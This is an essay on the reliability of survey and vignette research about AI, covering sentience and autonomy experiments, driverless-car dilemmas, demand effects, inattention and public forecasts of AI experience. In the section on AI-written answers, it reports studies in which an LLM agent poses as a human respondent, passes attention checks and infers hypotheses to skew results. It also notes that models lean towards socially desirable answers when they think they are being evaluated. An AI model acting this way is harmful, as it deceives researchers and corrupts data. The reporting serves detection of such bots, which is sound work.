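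The text on autonomy did not mention feelings, but it raised ratings of Corion's sentience by about 30 points on a scale from 0 to 100. That is an effect of d = 1.30, where d is the difference between two groups' means divided by the typical spread of ratings within a group. Researchers often call a d of 0.8 large. In Experiment 2, with 256 people, a description of Corion's senses and moods raised ratings of its autonomy by about 37 points, or d = 1.64.

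Some of the first shift comes from the text itself. In the autonomous version, Corion turns itself on when a cool breeze lowers the temperature of the room, which implies that it can detect the breeze. The sentience rating included the capacity to perceive with the senses, so readers could reasonably score Corion higher on that capacity. It would still be a mistake to attribute the whole effect on their later answers to autonomy.

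In their later answers, readers of the autonomous version agreed more strongly with statements such as "Robots/AIs deserve to be treated with respect" (d = 0.44). Experiment 1 alone can't show whether this was because they respected autonomy or because they suspected the AI had feelings.

In Experiments 3 and 4, with 741 and 1,451 people, every participant was told both whether Corion was autonomous and whether it was sentient. Describing one trait now shifted ratings of the other much less. In these experiments, Pauketat and colleagues measured the shifts by partial eta squared, the share of the variation in ratings that one feature explains after setting aside the variation explained by the others. The description of autonomy explained 0.02 of the variation in perceived sentience. The description of sentience explained 0.05 of the variation in perceived autonomy in Experiment 3 and 0.04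 in Experiment 4. On the same measure, the shifts in the first two experiments were about 0.30 and 0.40.

The effect of autonomy on respectful treatment also shrank, from about 0.05 in Experiment 1 to 0.01 and 0.02, as one would expect if much of the original effect came from a belief that Corion could feel. Some effect remained, so either people give some weight to autonomy itself or a few still suspected that Corion had feelings after reading that it had none.

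The results on policy were less consistent. In Experiment 2, reading about a sentient Corion increased support for bans on advanced AI (d = 0.30). In Experiment 3, it slightly reduced that support. Pauketat and colleagues offered two explanations. One was that ChatGPT had appeared between the two experiments and changed the news about AI. The other was that the explicit labels "autonomy" and "sentience" had seemed contradictory to readers who thought sentience included autonomy, because the machine was supposed to have one without the other. For Experiment 4 they dropped the labels, kept the descriptions and roughly doubled the sample. Sentience then had no detectable effect on support for bans. The labels can't be the whole explanation, because Experiment 2 had also used them, and removing them did not restore the increase in support found there.

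Experiment 2 found that describing an AI as sentient increased support for bans, but two larger experiments did not replicate this result. There is stronger evidence that describing an AI as autonomous makes AI in general seem more harmful. This effect appeared in all three experiments that varied autonomy, though it was small each time.

### The all-knowing car

Vignettes can also leave people with a false picture of a technology. Awad and colleagues admitted that it was unrealistic for the Moral Machine to present as certain who was on the road and who would die, but said this was necessary to keep the project manageable. In *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, Tolmeijer, Arpatzoglou and colleagues (2023) argue that such scenarios mislead the public about what driverless cars can do and which problems their makers still have to solve. A real car works with uncertain sensor readings and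 may not be able to distinguish a doctor from an athlete, or even an adult from a child, in the time it has.

A survey of 406 people in November 2021 was designed to show how easily answers change. Each person saw eight dilemmas in a more realistic drawing style and could answer "no preference". Participants chose that answer 18.9% of the time. In 62.5% of cases, they wanted the car to swerve, sparing the pedestrians and endangering its passengers. They chose swerving slightly more often under a 15-second time limit, but seeing the scene as a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer made no detectable difference.

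The same people then read six descriptions of driverless cars, all based on real data, and rated how likely they would be to use each car. On a scale from 0 to 1, the mean rating was 0.62 after the second of two neutral technical descriptions, 0.38 after the first description of crashes, 0.48 after the second, and 0.68 after the next one, which covered the cars' benefits and human drivers' own crash record. Tolmeijer and colleagues call these framing effects, but people may simply have been learning, since everyone read the descriptions in the same order and each one contained new facts.

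These results show that opinions about driverless cars were easy to change. Nobody measured what respondents believed about the cars before and after seeing the dilemmas, so the results don't show whether dilemmas create false expectations. Researchers could test this directly and inexpensively by showing crash dilemmas to a random half of a sample and then asking everyone how well a driverless car can tell a child from an adult.

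Evidence also suggests that many people doubt outcomes that a vignette presents as certain. In *Impact of uncertainty and ambiguous outcome phrasing on moral decision-making*, participants read moral dilemmas with outcomes that "will" happen, but mostly rated the chance of those outcomes below 100%. They were also less sure that killing one person would save the other five in "personal" dilemmas, such as pushing someone off a bridge, than in "impersonal" ones, such as diverting a trolley. Their estimates were correlated with their choices. A researcher who compares the two kinds of dilemma to learn how people feel about pushing is therefore partly measuring doubt about whether pushing would work.

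The causation could run the other way, since people who refuse to push may justify the refusal by deciding that pushing would fail. An experiment avoids this problem by varying the wording. According to *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, participants were less willing to sacrifice one person for several when they read that the outcomes "might" happen than when they read that the outcomes "will" happen.

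Respondents who accept the assumption of certainty may come away with a false idea of real cars. Those who reject it have answered a question about a crash with less certain outcomes than the one the researchers described, and the data don't show which respondents did so.

### Short texts, long texts and the word "hypothetical"

Telling respondents outright that a scenario was hypothetical made no detectable difference to the results of three well-known political experiments. Brutger, Kertzer and colleagues (2022), in *Abstraction and Detail in Experimental Design*, repeated the experiments to test whether people answer carelessly when they know that a situation isn't real. The experiments, each with more than 4,000 respondents, concerned a trade deal, the use of nuclear weapons and politicians' endorsements of an immigration policy. Some respondents read that the scenario was hypothetical,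 some read that it was real, and others got no such statement.

That is only partly reassuring about the label. Respondents knew what a trade deal was and had heard of nuclear weapons, so only the particular event was imaginary. A sentient machine is itself unfamiliar, and a reader who takes the scenario seriously may still have little idea what such a machine would be like.

The amount of detail mattered more. In the nuclear experiment, respondents read either the long original text or a shorter one. Telling respondents that nuclear weapons would work better than conventional ones raised support for using them in both versions, but by less in the long one. In the trade experiment, the researchers added either irrelevant background ("filler") or details that might affect how people reacted to the deal ("charged" details). Only the charged details clearly weakened the main effect. Extra text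 never reversed an effect, but it made respondents worse at recalling the fact that the researchers had varied.

Effect sizes from short vignettes are likely to overstate how much a feature would matter in practice. In a three-sentence text, the varied feature may be a third of everything the respondent knows about the AI. Someone who meets the same feature in a real product will also know its price, its maker and what other people think of it.

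This finding also makes the Corion results harder to interpret. Participants in Experiments 3 and 4 read about twice as many traits as those in Experiment 1, and longer texts tend to weaken effects. Some of the drop in autonomy's effect on respectful treatment may have come from the extra reading rather than from specifying whether Corion could feel.

### What the remedies cost

Adding detail is the most common remedy. Dafoe and colleagues tried stating the country's trade, alliances and military strength. Beliefs about those features, and about closely related ones such as joint military exercises, differed less between the two groups but in most cases still differed. Beliefs about region, religion, race, wealth and oil, which the text didn't mention, differed as much as before. Telling readers that the situation was general and not about any particular country had no effect.

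Adding detail can also make the problem worse. The word "democracy" shifts readers' beliefs about religion more when a story is set in the Middle East than when it has no location, because the two are more strongly linked there. A text that specifies more features is also more likely to describe something readers find hard to believe. Pauketat and colleagues point out that people can easily picture a machine that is autonomous but not sentient, such as a robot vacuum cleaner, or one that is both, such as Data in *Star Trek*. A machine that feels but can't act for itself is harder to imagine, yet half the descriptions in a balanced design must be of sentient machines, including some that can't act for themselves.

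Researchers can sometimes specify many details at once by naming a real case. Dafoe and colleagues report that naming Iran in another experiment reduced the unwanted shifts in belief without removing them. Researchers can't name a real case when the AI doesn't exist yet. They could name one from fiction, but the name would also bring to mind the plot of its story.

The best remedy in their tests was a story in which chance decides the feature. An officer shoots at the president of a fragile democracy, and either the president dies and the army takes over, or both the president and the democracy survive. Because luck decides the outcome, readers have little reason to picture two different kinds of country. Most of the unwanted shifts became much smaller. Democracy still reduced support for an attack, by slightly more than in the other versions, so the original conclusion was right in that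 case, even though the original design couldn't have established it.

Such stories are hard to write, and their results apply only to situations like the one described, in this case a country prone to coups. They can also introduce new associations, such as sympathy for a president who has survived a shooting. Even a lottery doesn't always stop readers from inferring other differences. In a study of subsidised childcare, some employees won a place by lottery and others didn't, but readers still drew different conclusions about the firm, possibly because a winner could suppose there were many places and a loser that there were few.

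In a story about AI, a hospital could buy forty identical machines and draw lots to decide which ones get software that lets them choose their own tasks. Readers would then have no reason to think that the autonomous machines came from a richer hospital or a more reckless maker. But many might still believe that the software had made those machines able to feel, and the lottery can't prevent that, because these readers see feeling as a result of autonomy. Nobody knows whether autonomy really would bring feeling with it, so researchers can't tell whether this belief is part of the true effect of autonomy or a distortion they should try to remove.

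Measuring background beliefs is easier than controlling them. After the vignette, researchers can ask, for example, whether the machine can feel, who made it, and how safe it is, then compare the answers between groups. These questions take up survey time and detect only the shifts that someone thought to ask about. They can also reveal a problem but not correct it. Comparing only those respondents who think the machine can't feel would undo the random assignment, as Frank and colleagues' exclusions based on response time did. Still, a few extra questions are worth including because they help show whether a claimed effect is in doubt. Dafoe and colleagues found signs that researchers were aware of the problem in only 14% of the published scenario-based experiments they reviewed.

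Open-ended questions about what people imagined can reveal beliefs that no researcher would have put on a list. Before its 2026 world survey, the polling company Gallup interviewed 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and Britain about its draft questions. Lau and Nugroho, in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, report that most took "AI" to mean chatbots and left out search tools and smart home devices. Defining AI abstractly as computers doing things that usually require human thinking confused people more than it helped. Gallup replaced that definition with common uses and the names of products familiar in each country. A vignette about future AI can use only part of this solution, because familiar products may lead readers to imagine today's AI.

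Interviews like these are slow, so they usually come before a survey and involve few people. Tolmeijer and colleagues prefer interactive three-dimensional scenes, which leave less to the imagination. Software may make interviews cheaper. In October 2025, the polling firm Second Raven had an AI interviewer ask 500 Americans what they had been thinking of when they judged whether AI products do more good than harm (*What Do People Really Think About AI?*). Among those who had thought only about effects on individuals, 62% said that the benefits outweighed the drawbacks, compared with 31% of those who had also considered society. The firm concluded that what people had in mind determined their answers. But people who already distrust AI may be more likely to think about its effects on society, in which case their opinions shaped what they had in mind.

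## Are respondents sincere, attentive and human?

Even when respondents picture the AI the researchers had in mind, their answers may not be usable. Some may say what they think the researchers want to hear, some may click without reading, and some may have a chatbot fill in the survey. Researchers know most about the first problem, and the evidence on it is fairly reassuring. Chatbot use is a recent problem, and how common it is varies greatly between the companies that supply respondents.

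### Guessing what the researchers want

Demand effects distort results when respondents guess a study's purpose and answer to suit it. AI vignettes look vulnerable to this. Someone who reads that Corion can switch itself on and change its own goals, and must then rate how sentient it is, may guess what the researchers expect.

Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested whether knowing a study's hypothesis changes how respondents answer. More than 12,000 people took part in five online surveys that repeated well-known experiments. One, like the main experiment of Dafoe and colleagues, was about attacking a country that was developing nuclear weapons and was either a democracy or a non-democracy. In another, respondents read about a welfare recipient who was either unlucky or lazy. A random part of each sample was first told what the researchers expected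 to find. If respondents like to help researchers confirm their hypotheses, the expected effect should have been larger in this group.

Mummolo and Peterson told some respondents that the researchers expected one result and told others that they expected the opposite, but this did not increase the measured effects. They then offered some respondents a 25-cent bonus for answers that supported the hypothesis. On Mechanical Turk, the bonus increased the effect of democracy by 14 percentage points and the effect of the welfare recipient's laziness by about 5. In samples from the survey company Qualtrics, even the bonus made no detectable difference.

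Some people may work out the hypothesis unaided, which would inflate the results in every group. About a third of the respondents who had been told nothing picked the right hypothesis from a list of six or seven. Mummolo and Peterson tested whether people who had guessed correctly in one experiment responded differently in the next. The effect was 6 points larger among these respondents than among the others, a gap that could be due to chance. If the gap were real and entirely due to respondents trying to confirm the hypothesis, it would inflate an average effect by two or three points, from about 18 to 21. A three-point error would hardly matter for the 22-point effect of emotional expression that Ladak and colleagues found, but it would be half of their 6-point effect of describing an artificial being as somewhat autonomous.

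### Pushing respondents on purpose

Researchers can also check for demand effects in their own study. *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2019) proposes pushing some respondents towards higher answers and others towards lower ones. If the push is stronger than any hint in the original study, the undistorted average must lie between the averages of the two groups.

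For a comparison between two versions of a vignette, demand matters only if it differs between them:

measured effect = true effect + demand in version 1 − demand in version 0

If readers of both versions of a vignette add five points of blame to please the researchers, the difference between the versions is still correct, but both averages are five points too high. A claim about how strongly people blame the machine would therefore be wrong. Random assignment doesn't guarantee that both groups shift their answers by the same amount, because the wording that varies may reveal what the researchers want.

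Let a⁺ be the average answer when researchers push respondents up and a⁻ the average when they push them down. The bounds on the true effect are then:

a₁⁻ − a₀⁺ ≤ true effect ≤ a₁⁺ − a₀⁻

The lower bound assumes demand inflated the measured effect by as much as the pushes allow, and the upper bound assumes demand reduced it by as much. In the invented hospital study, readers rated how much blame the AI system deserved. Suppose the researchers now recruit four more groups. They tell some groups that they expect people to give higher ratings than they normally would, and tell the others that they expect lower ones.

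| Version | Pushed down | Original study | Pushed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody saw the decision | 59 | 61 | 63 |
| A nurse approved it | 46 | 48 | 50 |

The true effect lies between 9 points (59 − 50) and 17 points (63 − 46). Demand effects alone can't explain the result, although the researchers still have to allow for sampling error in these bounds.

Participants respond much more to a strong push than to a weak one. De Quidt and colleagues tested both on about 19,000 people in eleven tasks, such as dividing money with a stranger or working for pay. For the weak push, they told participants what the researchers expected. For the strong push, they told participants "You will do us a favor if you" do more, or less, than usual. With the weak push, the gap between the "more" and "less" groups averaged 0.13 standard deviations and never exceeded 0.29. With the strong push, it averaged 0.6.

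Ratings in the hospital study have a standard deviation of 28, so the four-point gaps in the table are typical of the weak push, while the strong push would produce gaps of about 17 points. If the averages were 53 to 70 without the nurse and 39 to 56 with her, the bounds would stretch from −3 to 31, and the researchers could no longer rule out that the nurse makes no difference. De Quidt and colleagues think the weak push already gives respondents a stronger hint than most studies do, so they consider its narrower bounds sufficient for most purposes. That is a judgement, because nobody can observe how strong the hints in the original study were.

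The method also assumes that participants don't, on average, do the opposite of what the researchers ask. In an earlier version of the paper, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2017) estimated that only about 5% did. They also found that sensitivity to demand differed little between choices for real money and hypothetical choices, which matters because vignettes are always hypothetical. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026), a review, concludes that demand probably has a limited impact and that good design can normally deal with it.

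### Does this cover vignettes about AI?

Nobody appears to have published either kind of test on a vignette about future AI. The closest is a moral dilemma experiment, one of three in *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*. The three experiments had 2,254 participants from Prolific, which recruits people for paid online studies. Learning the hypothesis changed what participants believed the study was about but had no detectable effect on their judgements.

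Hints about what researchers expect may influence answers about AI more than answers about familiar topics. Most Americans have some view about welfare or war before they take a survey, and a hint may not change it. Someone who has never wondered whether a machine can be wronged has less of a prior view to rely on and might take the researchers' expectation as a clue to the sensible answer. Mummolo and Peterson accept that some topics may be more vulnerable than the ones they tested. The concern about AI is still only an argument, but the bounding method would make it easy to test.

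A study's design gives a rough indication of whether respondents could guess what it was testing. A person who reads one version of a story can't see what the researchers changed, and in a conjoint experiment so many attributes vary that no single one stands out. Guessing is easier when the same person judges several versions in a row. In the study by Tolmeijer and colleagues, respondents rated their willingness to use driverless cars after each of six descriptions. Many probably noticed that they were supposed to react to the bad news about crashes.

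### Wanting to look good

Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good. It can work against a hypothesis as well as for it, because respondents want to look good whatever the researchers hope to find. In one experiment, Mummolo and Peterson asked respondents whether they would call a job applicant for an interview. An earlier study had found that real employers discriminated against applicants with stereotypically African American names, but the survey respondents showed no such discrimination. Mummolo and Peterson suspect that the difference in setting explains this. Part of that difference may be that respondents sacrifice nothing by being fair in a survey.

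Telling people the hypothesis doesn't measure this bias, so the reassuring results on demand effects don't apply to it. The bias could matter for the driverless-car studies, especially for the share of respondents who chose each answer. Nearly all of Bigman and Gray's respondents chose to treat men and women equally. Some may have held that view firmly, while others may have picked it because nobody could object to it. The answer's wording may also have raised its share.

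A list experiment is one way to check whether respondents are sincere. Half of them see four harmless statements, and the other half see the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "A car should save a woman before a man". Everyone reports only how many statements they agree with. If the averages are 2.0 and 2.3, about 30% agree with the sensitive statement, though none of them has had to admit it. The estimate needs a large sample because the four harmless statements add a lot of noise.

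### Careless answers

People who don't read a vignette can't react to the detail that varies in it. If a fraction c of respondents answer carelessly, and do so in the same way in both groups, then:

measured effect = (1 − c) × effect among attentive respondents

If one in five respondents is careless, a true effect of 13 points appears as 10.4. Carelessness makes effects harder to find and rarely creates one.

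If careless respondents choose between "yes" and "no" at random, they pull the measured share toward 50%. The measured share is then (1 − c) × the true share + c × 50%, where c is the fraction of respondents who are careless. If 20% are careless and 10% of attentive people would give a robot the vote, the measured share is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 50% = 18%, nearly twice the true figure. The error disappears for a view held by half the population and is largest, relative to the true share, for the rarest views. In practice, not all careless respondents answer at random. Some always click the first answer, which inflates the share for whichever answer the researchers put there.

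Bigman and Gray lost about a fifth of their first sample to attention checks. In *Hey! Participants in survey experiments aren’t paying attention*, Gaurav Sood pointed out another sign of inattention, in Mummolo and Peterson's data. Respondents were given a short statement of the hypothesis and had to pick it from a list a few minutes later. In the Qualtrics samples, seeing the statement mostly raised the share of correct answers by 10 percentage points or less.

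Sood argues that the demand effects were weak because few people noticed what the researchers wanted. The arithmetic supports this. If the statement changed the beliefs of 15% of respondents, and each of them shifted by 10 points to please the researchers, the average would move by only 1.5 points, which most of these experiments could not have detected. The 14-point jump on Mechanical Turk when money was at stake also suggests that people can do what researchers want once they have a reason to read closely.

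Mummolo and Peterson list inattention among the likely causes of their result, so the dispute is about how reassuring that result is. Demand is a small problem in an ordinary online survey whether respondents are principled or distracted. But if they are distracted, the survey understates effects, and the percentages giving each answer are unreliable.

Removing careless respondents can create other problems. De Quidt and colleagues found some evidence in 2017 that attentive participants respond more strongly to experimenter demand, so a filtered sample may contain more people who notice what the researchers want. An attention check placed after the vignette, like the one Bonnefon and colleagues used, can also undo the random assignment if one version of the story is duller or harder to follow than another, as Frank and colleagues' exclusions did. Placing the check before the vignette avoids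 this.

### Answers written by AI

*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) showed that software can now complete a whole survey while posing as a person. Westwood's program passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks using o4-mini, a model that newer ones have since surpassed. Running the program cost about five cents per survey, while a typical survey pays $1.50.

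A small number of fake respondents can change a poll's result. Westwood examined seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 American presidential campaign, which averaged about 1,600 respondents each. Between 10 and 52 fake respondents who all favoured one candidate would have been enough to change who was ahead.

For experiments, the more worrying finding concerns demand effects. Westwood gave the program the story about attacking a country with a nuclear programme. Among Mummolo and Peterson's human respondents, 50% supported attacking a non-democracy and 41% a democracy, a gap of 9 points. The program's figures were 57% and 23%, a gap of 34 points, and it correctly identified the study's purpose in at least 84% of trials. Westwood concludes that it inferred the hypothesis and answered to fit. Its training data may also have included the original study or many discussions of it.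 Either way, if a tenth of a sample's answers came from the program, the measured gap would rise from 9 points to 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 34 = 11.5. Unlike careless respondents, who shrink an effect, the program would enlarge it and make the experiment look successful. The distortion was much smaller in the welfare experiment, at about 3 points, so its size depends on the topic.

Westwood had shown what was possible but had not measured how often it happens. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) objected in *Reply to Westwood* that the debate did not distinguish between people who get help from a chatbot, programs that complete a survey when someone gives them the link, and programs that keep up a false identity on a survey platform for months. In their view, Westwood had demonstrated only the second. One of these researchers works for Prolific, and another used to advise it.

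Two attempts to measure the problem in the field got different results. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports on a study that Prolific paid for and that used Prolific's own detection tool. The tool flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and about 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk. Most of the flagged responses were poor, which suggested older scripted bots, since chatbots did better than people on the same survey. Westwood had declined to join the study and objected that outsiders could not examine the tool.

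In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) first tried their tests for AI respondents on people who took the survey in person. They kept the five tests that worked best and counted any respondent who failed at least one as possibly AI.

| Source of respondents | Number | Failed at least one test |
|---|---|---|
| People tested in person | 211 | 2.4% |
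| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk | 100 | 41.0% |

These samples are small, and some of the respondents who failed will be real people who pasted in text or looked things up. That may partly explain why the figures are higher than in the Prolific study, which also used only respondents with good records. A program designed with full knowledge of the tests passed them, but it cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1, so Zhang and colleagues doubt that they missed many like it. Mechanical Turk, which stopped taking new customers at the end of July 2026, was by far the worst source in both studies.

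Zhang and colleagues ended their survey by asking respondents how ethical it is to use AI to complete online surveys. Respondents who failed the tests gave an average rating of 2.47, compared with 1.04 for those who passed. The overall average was 2.33 on Mechanical Turk and 0.86 among people tested in person. After the researchers removed the suspect responses, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22, and the remaining difference from the in-person average could have been due to chance. Treating the raw Mechanical Turk average as public opinion would therefore have made people seem far more accepting of this use of AI than they are.

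*Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models* cites earlier work which found that language models, too, lean towards socially desirable traits when they infer that they are being evaluated. If a few respondents to a survey about how people should treat machines were language models, their answers could make the public look kinder than it is.

Partial help from chatbots is harder to detect and probably more common. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* puts reported use at close to a third in paid online tasks that involve a lot of text. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* found that 45% of participants in a Prolific pilot study copied or pasted something on a page with an open-ended question. Ratings are less exposed, because clicking a number from 0 to 100 is quicker than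 consulting a chatbot. Questions that ask people to describe the machine they had imagined are the most exposed. A chatbot will answer them fluently, but researchers will get its prediction of what people imagine instead of the respondent's own account.

Surveys that anyone can enter are at particular risk of receiving responses written by AI. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a foot-care survey that its organisers advertised openly in September 2025, expecting about 60 responses. They had 32 after three weeks and 2,334 after four, and most of the 2,334 were apparently written by AI. The Moral Machine also let anyone take part, and a similar website today would need a way to tell human visitors from software.

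Human fraud also persists. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes an international trade in survey accounts, in which people abroad pose as local respondents for the money. An effect may still hold if the impostors read the vignette, but a sample that includes people in other countries cannot support a claim about what Americans think.

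Westwood recommends recruiting people through their postal addresses or from carefully vetted long-term panels, which costs more. For existing studies, the date and platform are good clues to whether chatbots could have answered. No chatbot answered Bonnefon and colleagues' questions on Mechanical Turk in 2015. If someone repeated their survey there now and got different answers, the public might have changed its mind about driverless cars, or software might have given some of the answers.

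## Do people have settled views about AI that does not exist yet?

People can answer a survey question carefully and honestly even if they had no opinion on the subject until they were asked. Survey researchers call such an answer a non-attitude. It counts as much in the final percentage as the answer of someone who has thought about the subject for years. Surveys about future AI probably collect many non-attitudes, since few people have had to decide whether a machine that feels pain should be able to sue its owner.

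### Opinions on laws that don't exist

In the 1960s, the political scientist Philip Converse studied a survey that had asked the same people the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had tossed a coin. Real changes of mind could explain some of the switching, but people who change their minds gradually should move further from their first answer over time. On one question, about whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, the 1956 answers predicted the 1960 answers about as well as they predicted the 1958 ones. Converse concluded that a minority held firm views on that question and that the others answered more or less at random.

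If s is the share of people with firm views, and everyone else tosses a coin, then:

share taking the same side twice = s + (1 − s) / 2

For 13 in 20, s is 0.30, so on this account 70% of respondents had no view. Christopher Achen, another political scientist, objected in 1975 that a vague question can make a stable opinion look unstable, because people read the question differently each time. When he allowed for this kind of error, most of the instability disappeared.

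Some people will give an opinion on a law that doesn't exist. In a Cincinnati survey that George Bishop and colleagues published in 1980, about a third of respondents took a position on repealing the "Public Affairs Act of 1975", which the researchers had made up. Far fewer did so when interviewers first asked whether they had an opinion. The *Washington Post* asked a national sample about the same law in 1995, and more people took a side when the question added that President Clinton, or the Republicans in Congress, wanted to repeal it. Respondents used cues in the question, such as a familiar name, to work out a plausible position rather than simply guessing.

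A vignette gives respondents more information than the name of a law does. Someone who has just read three sentences about a sentient machine has a case to judge, and may judge it sensibly. But the survey can't show whether that person would give the same answer a month later, or after hearing one more fact.

### The nanotechnology surveys

Researchers faced the same problem in the 2000s with nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of billionths of a metre. In 2004, Michael Cobb and Jane Macoubrie surveyed 1,536 Americans by telephone. More than 80% had heard little or nothing about the subject, but 40% expected its benefits to exceed its risks, and 22% expected the opposite. About a third said the most important risk to avoid was the loss of privacy to tiny surveillance devices. Others picked an arms race or the uncontrolled spread of self-replicating robots. Those robots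 never appeared, and nanotechnology reached most shoppers in sunscreen, coatings and stain-resistant fabric.

In 2009, Dan Kahan and colleagues published a later experiment on how a little information affects such opinions. Some respondents read two short paragraphs on the possible benefits and risks of nanotechnology, and the others did not. The paragraphs hardly changed the average opinion, but they made people who favoured free markets and established authority more positive, and people who favoured equality and collective action more worried. Without the paragraphs, the two groups differed little. Nanotechnology never became much of a public issue, so a forecast of a national political fight based on this result would have been wrong.

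### Rights for a machine nobody has identified

People eventually learned what nanotechnology was from products that used it. Survey respondents can't yet check their idea of sentient AI against a real case, because researchers have not agreed on any example of it or on a test that would identify one.

Martínez and Winter (2021), in *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence*, asked 1,061 American adults how far the law should protect nine groups. One group was sentient AI, "capable of feeling pleasure and pain, assuming its existence". Its mean rating was 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 94 for people in the respondents' own country, 73 for animals and 48 for corporations. About 33% accepted or leaned towards the view that sentient AI includes at least some "persons", and 35% thought it should be able to bring a lawsuit in at least some cases. Sentient AI ranked last of the nine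 groups on both questions.

The 67% who did not endorse personhood include people who said they didn't know enough, so the figure does not show that two-thirds oppose these rights. Martínez and Winter offered several other answers, such as "insufficient knowledge" and "it depends", and calculated the percentages from all responses.

The mean of 50 is also hard to interpret, since it is the middle of the scale. The published confidence interval implies a standard deviation of about 31 points. If everyone had clicked on a random point on the scale, the mean would have been 50 and the standard deviation 29. The answers weren't all random, because liberals wanted more protection for sentient AI than conservatives did. But these figures could come from a public with strong, opposing convictions or from one with hardly any.

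Martínez and Winter asked a question similar to the one about the Public Affairs Act: how much does the legal system already protect each group? The mean answer for sentient AI was 24 out of 100, although the law doesn't recognise any such group. Some respondents may have been thinking of the laws that protect a company's software as property. Others had probably never thought about the question and chose a low number that seemed reasonable.

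### What the public and AI researchers expect

In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers the same questions in May 2024. The questions were about "subjective experience", meaning that a system perceives and feels things from its own point of view. The AI researchers had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, and only about 6% of those who received the invitation took part.

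The two groups made similar forecasts. The median member of the public put the chance that such a system already existed at 5%, rising to 30% by 2034 and 60% by 2100. The AI researchers' medians were 1%, 25% and 70%. The public gave a higher median chance that it would never happen, 25% compared with the researchers' 10%. Both groups were, on average, only "somewhat confident" in these numbers.

Different words for the same idea produced quite different answers. Early in the survey, respondents estimated when an AI system would more likely than not have each of eight mental capacities. Among the public, 24% answered "never" for subjective experience, 47% for positive or negative feelings such as pleasure and pain, and 52% for emotions. Yet the fuller definition of subjective experience that respondents read later included pleasure and pain. Philosophers usually define sentience as a kind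 of subjective experience, but only 49% of the public thought sentience required subjective experience, while 83% thought it required self-awareness. A survey about "sentient AI" may therefore partly measure opinion about self-aware machines.

Support for a ban varies even more. In Dreksler and colleagues' public sample, 31% agreed that governments should ban AI with subjective experience and 41% disagreed. Later the same year, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, found 57% support for banning the development of sentient AI. Both surveys recruited Americans through Prolific with quotas meant to match the population. The 57% excludes people who answered "no opinion", but that explains only part of the difference. Among people in the earlier survey who took a side, 31 / (31 + 41) = 43% favoured a ban. The surveys also used different terms,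 and Dreksler and colleagues asked about the ban alongside milder proposals, such as regulation or discouragement. Someone who wants the government to act may support a ban when they see no other option but reject it when they also see milder ones.

### One sentence about safeguards

Dreksler and colleagues also ran an experiment that shows how much can depend on something a question leaves out. Respondents imagined working at a technology company ten years in the future and coming to believe that its largest AI model had subjective experience. One group learned nothing more. Another read that the company had safeguards and norms to make negative or painful experiences less likely, and a third read that it had none. Everyone then rated their support for the project from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support). (The paper's methods section says that the public skipped the experiments,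 but the supplement gives results for 768 members of the public as well as 525 AI researchers.)

| What respondents read | AI researchers: mean | AI researchers: in favour | Public: mean | Public: in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about safeguards | 0.52 | 54% | 0.04 | 42% |
| Safeguards in place | 0.54 | 56% | 0.25 | 48% |
| No safeguards | −0.60 | 22% | −0.70 | 21% |

Among AI researchers, stating that there were safeguards made almost no difference, while stating that there were none reduced support by more than a full point. The simplest explanation is that researchers who read nothing about safeguards assumed that the company had them. Suppose a fraction q of the people in that group assumed safeguards and the others assumed none. Then:

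mean with no information = q × mean with safeguards + (1 − q) × mean without

This gives q = 0.98 for the researchers and 0.78 for the public, so the public may have been less ready to trust the company. But chance could explain the public's gain from 0.04 to 0.25, as well as the difference between the two groups in how much safeguards helped.

Another possible explanation is that readers who were told nothing about safeguards assumed nothing about them, because they may never have considered that the model could suffer. The sentence about missing safeguards would have raised that possibility and also made the company look reckless, which is a failure of information equivalence. The sentence about existing safeguards would have raised the possibility too, but also reassured readers, so support didn't change. The means are consistent with both explanations. Dreksler and colleagues could have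 distinguished them by asking the readers who were told nothing about safeguards whether they thought the company had any, and whether they had already considered the question.

What the 54% means depends on what respondents had in mind. If they assumed safeguards, it measures support for a project that has them, and a company without them can't cite it as support for its own project. If they hadn't thought about suffering at all, it measures a first reaction that one sentence can overturn. In either case, an accurate report of the figure would have to mention safeguards.

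### A conscious chatbot or a talking rock

People disagree about whether ChatGPT feels anything, even though it already exists, and two well-known results about it seem to contradict each other. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025), 975 Americans rated how far various entities can experience pain and pleasure, on scales from 0 to 100. Their ratings of ChatGPT were statistically indistinguishable from their ratings of a rock. But in a 2024 study by Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming, 67% of 300 Americans attributed some possibility of conscious experience to ChatGPT, according to Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'*. The University of Waterloo's statement on that study, *Is AI conscious?* (2024), carried the headline that "most people say yes".

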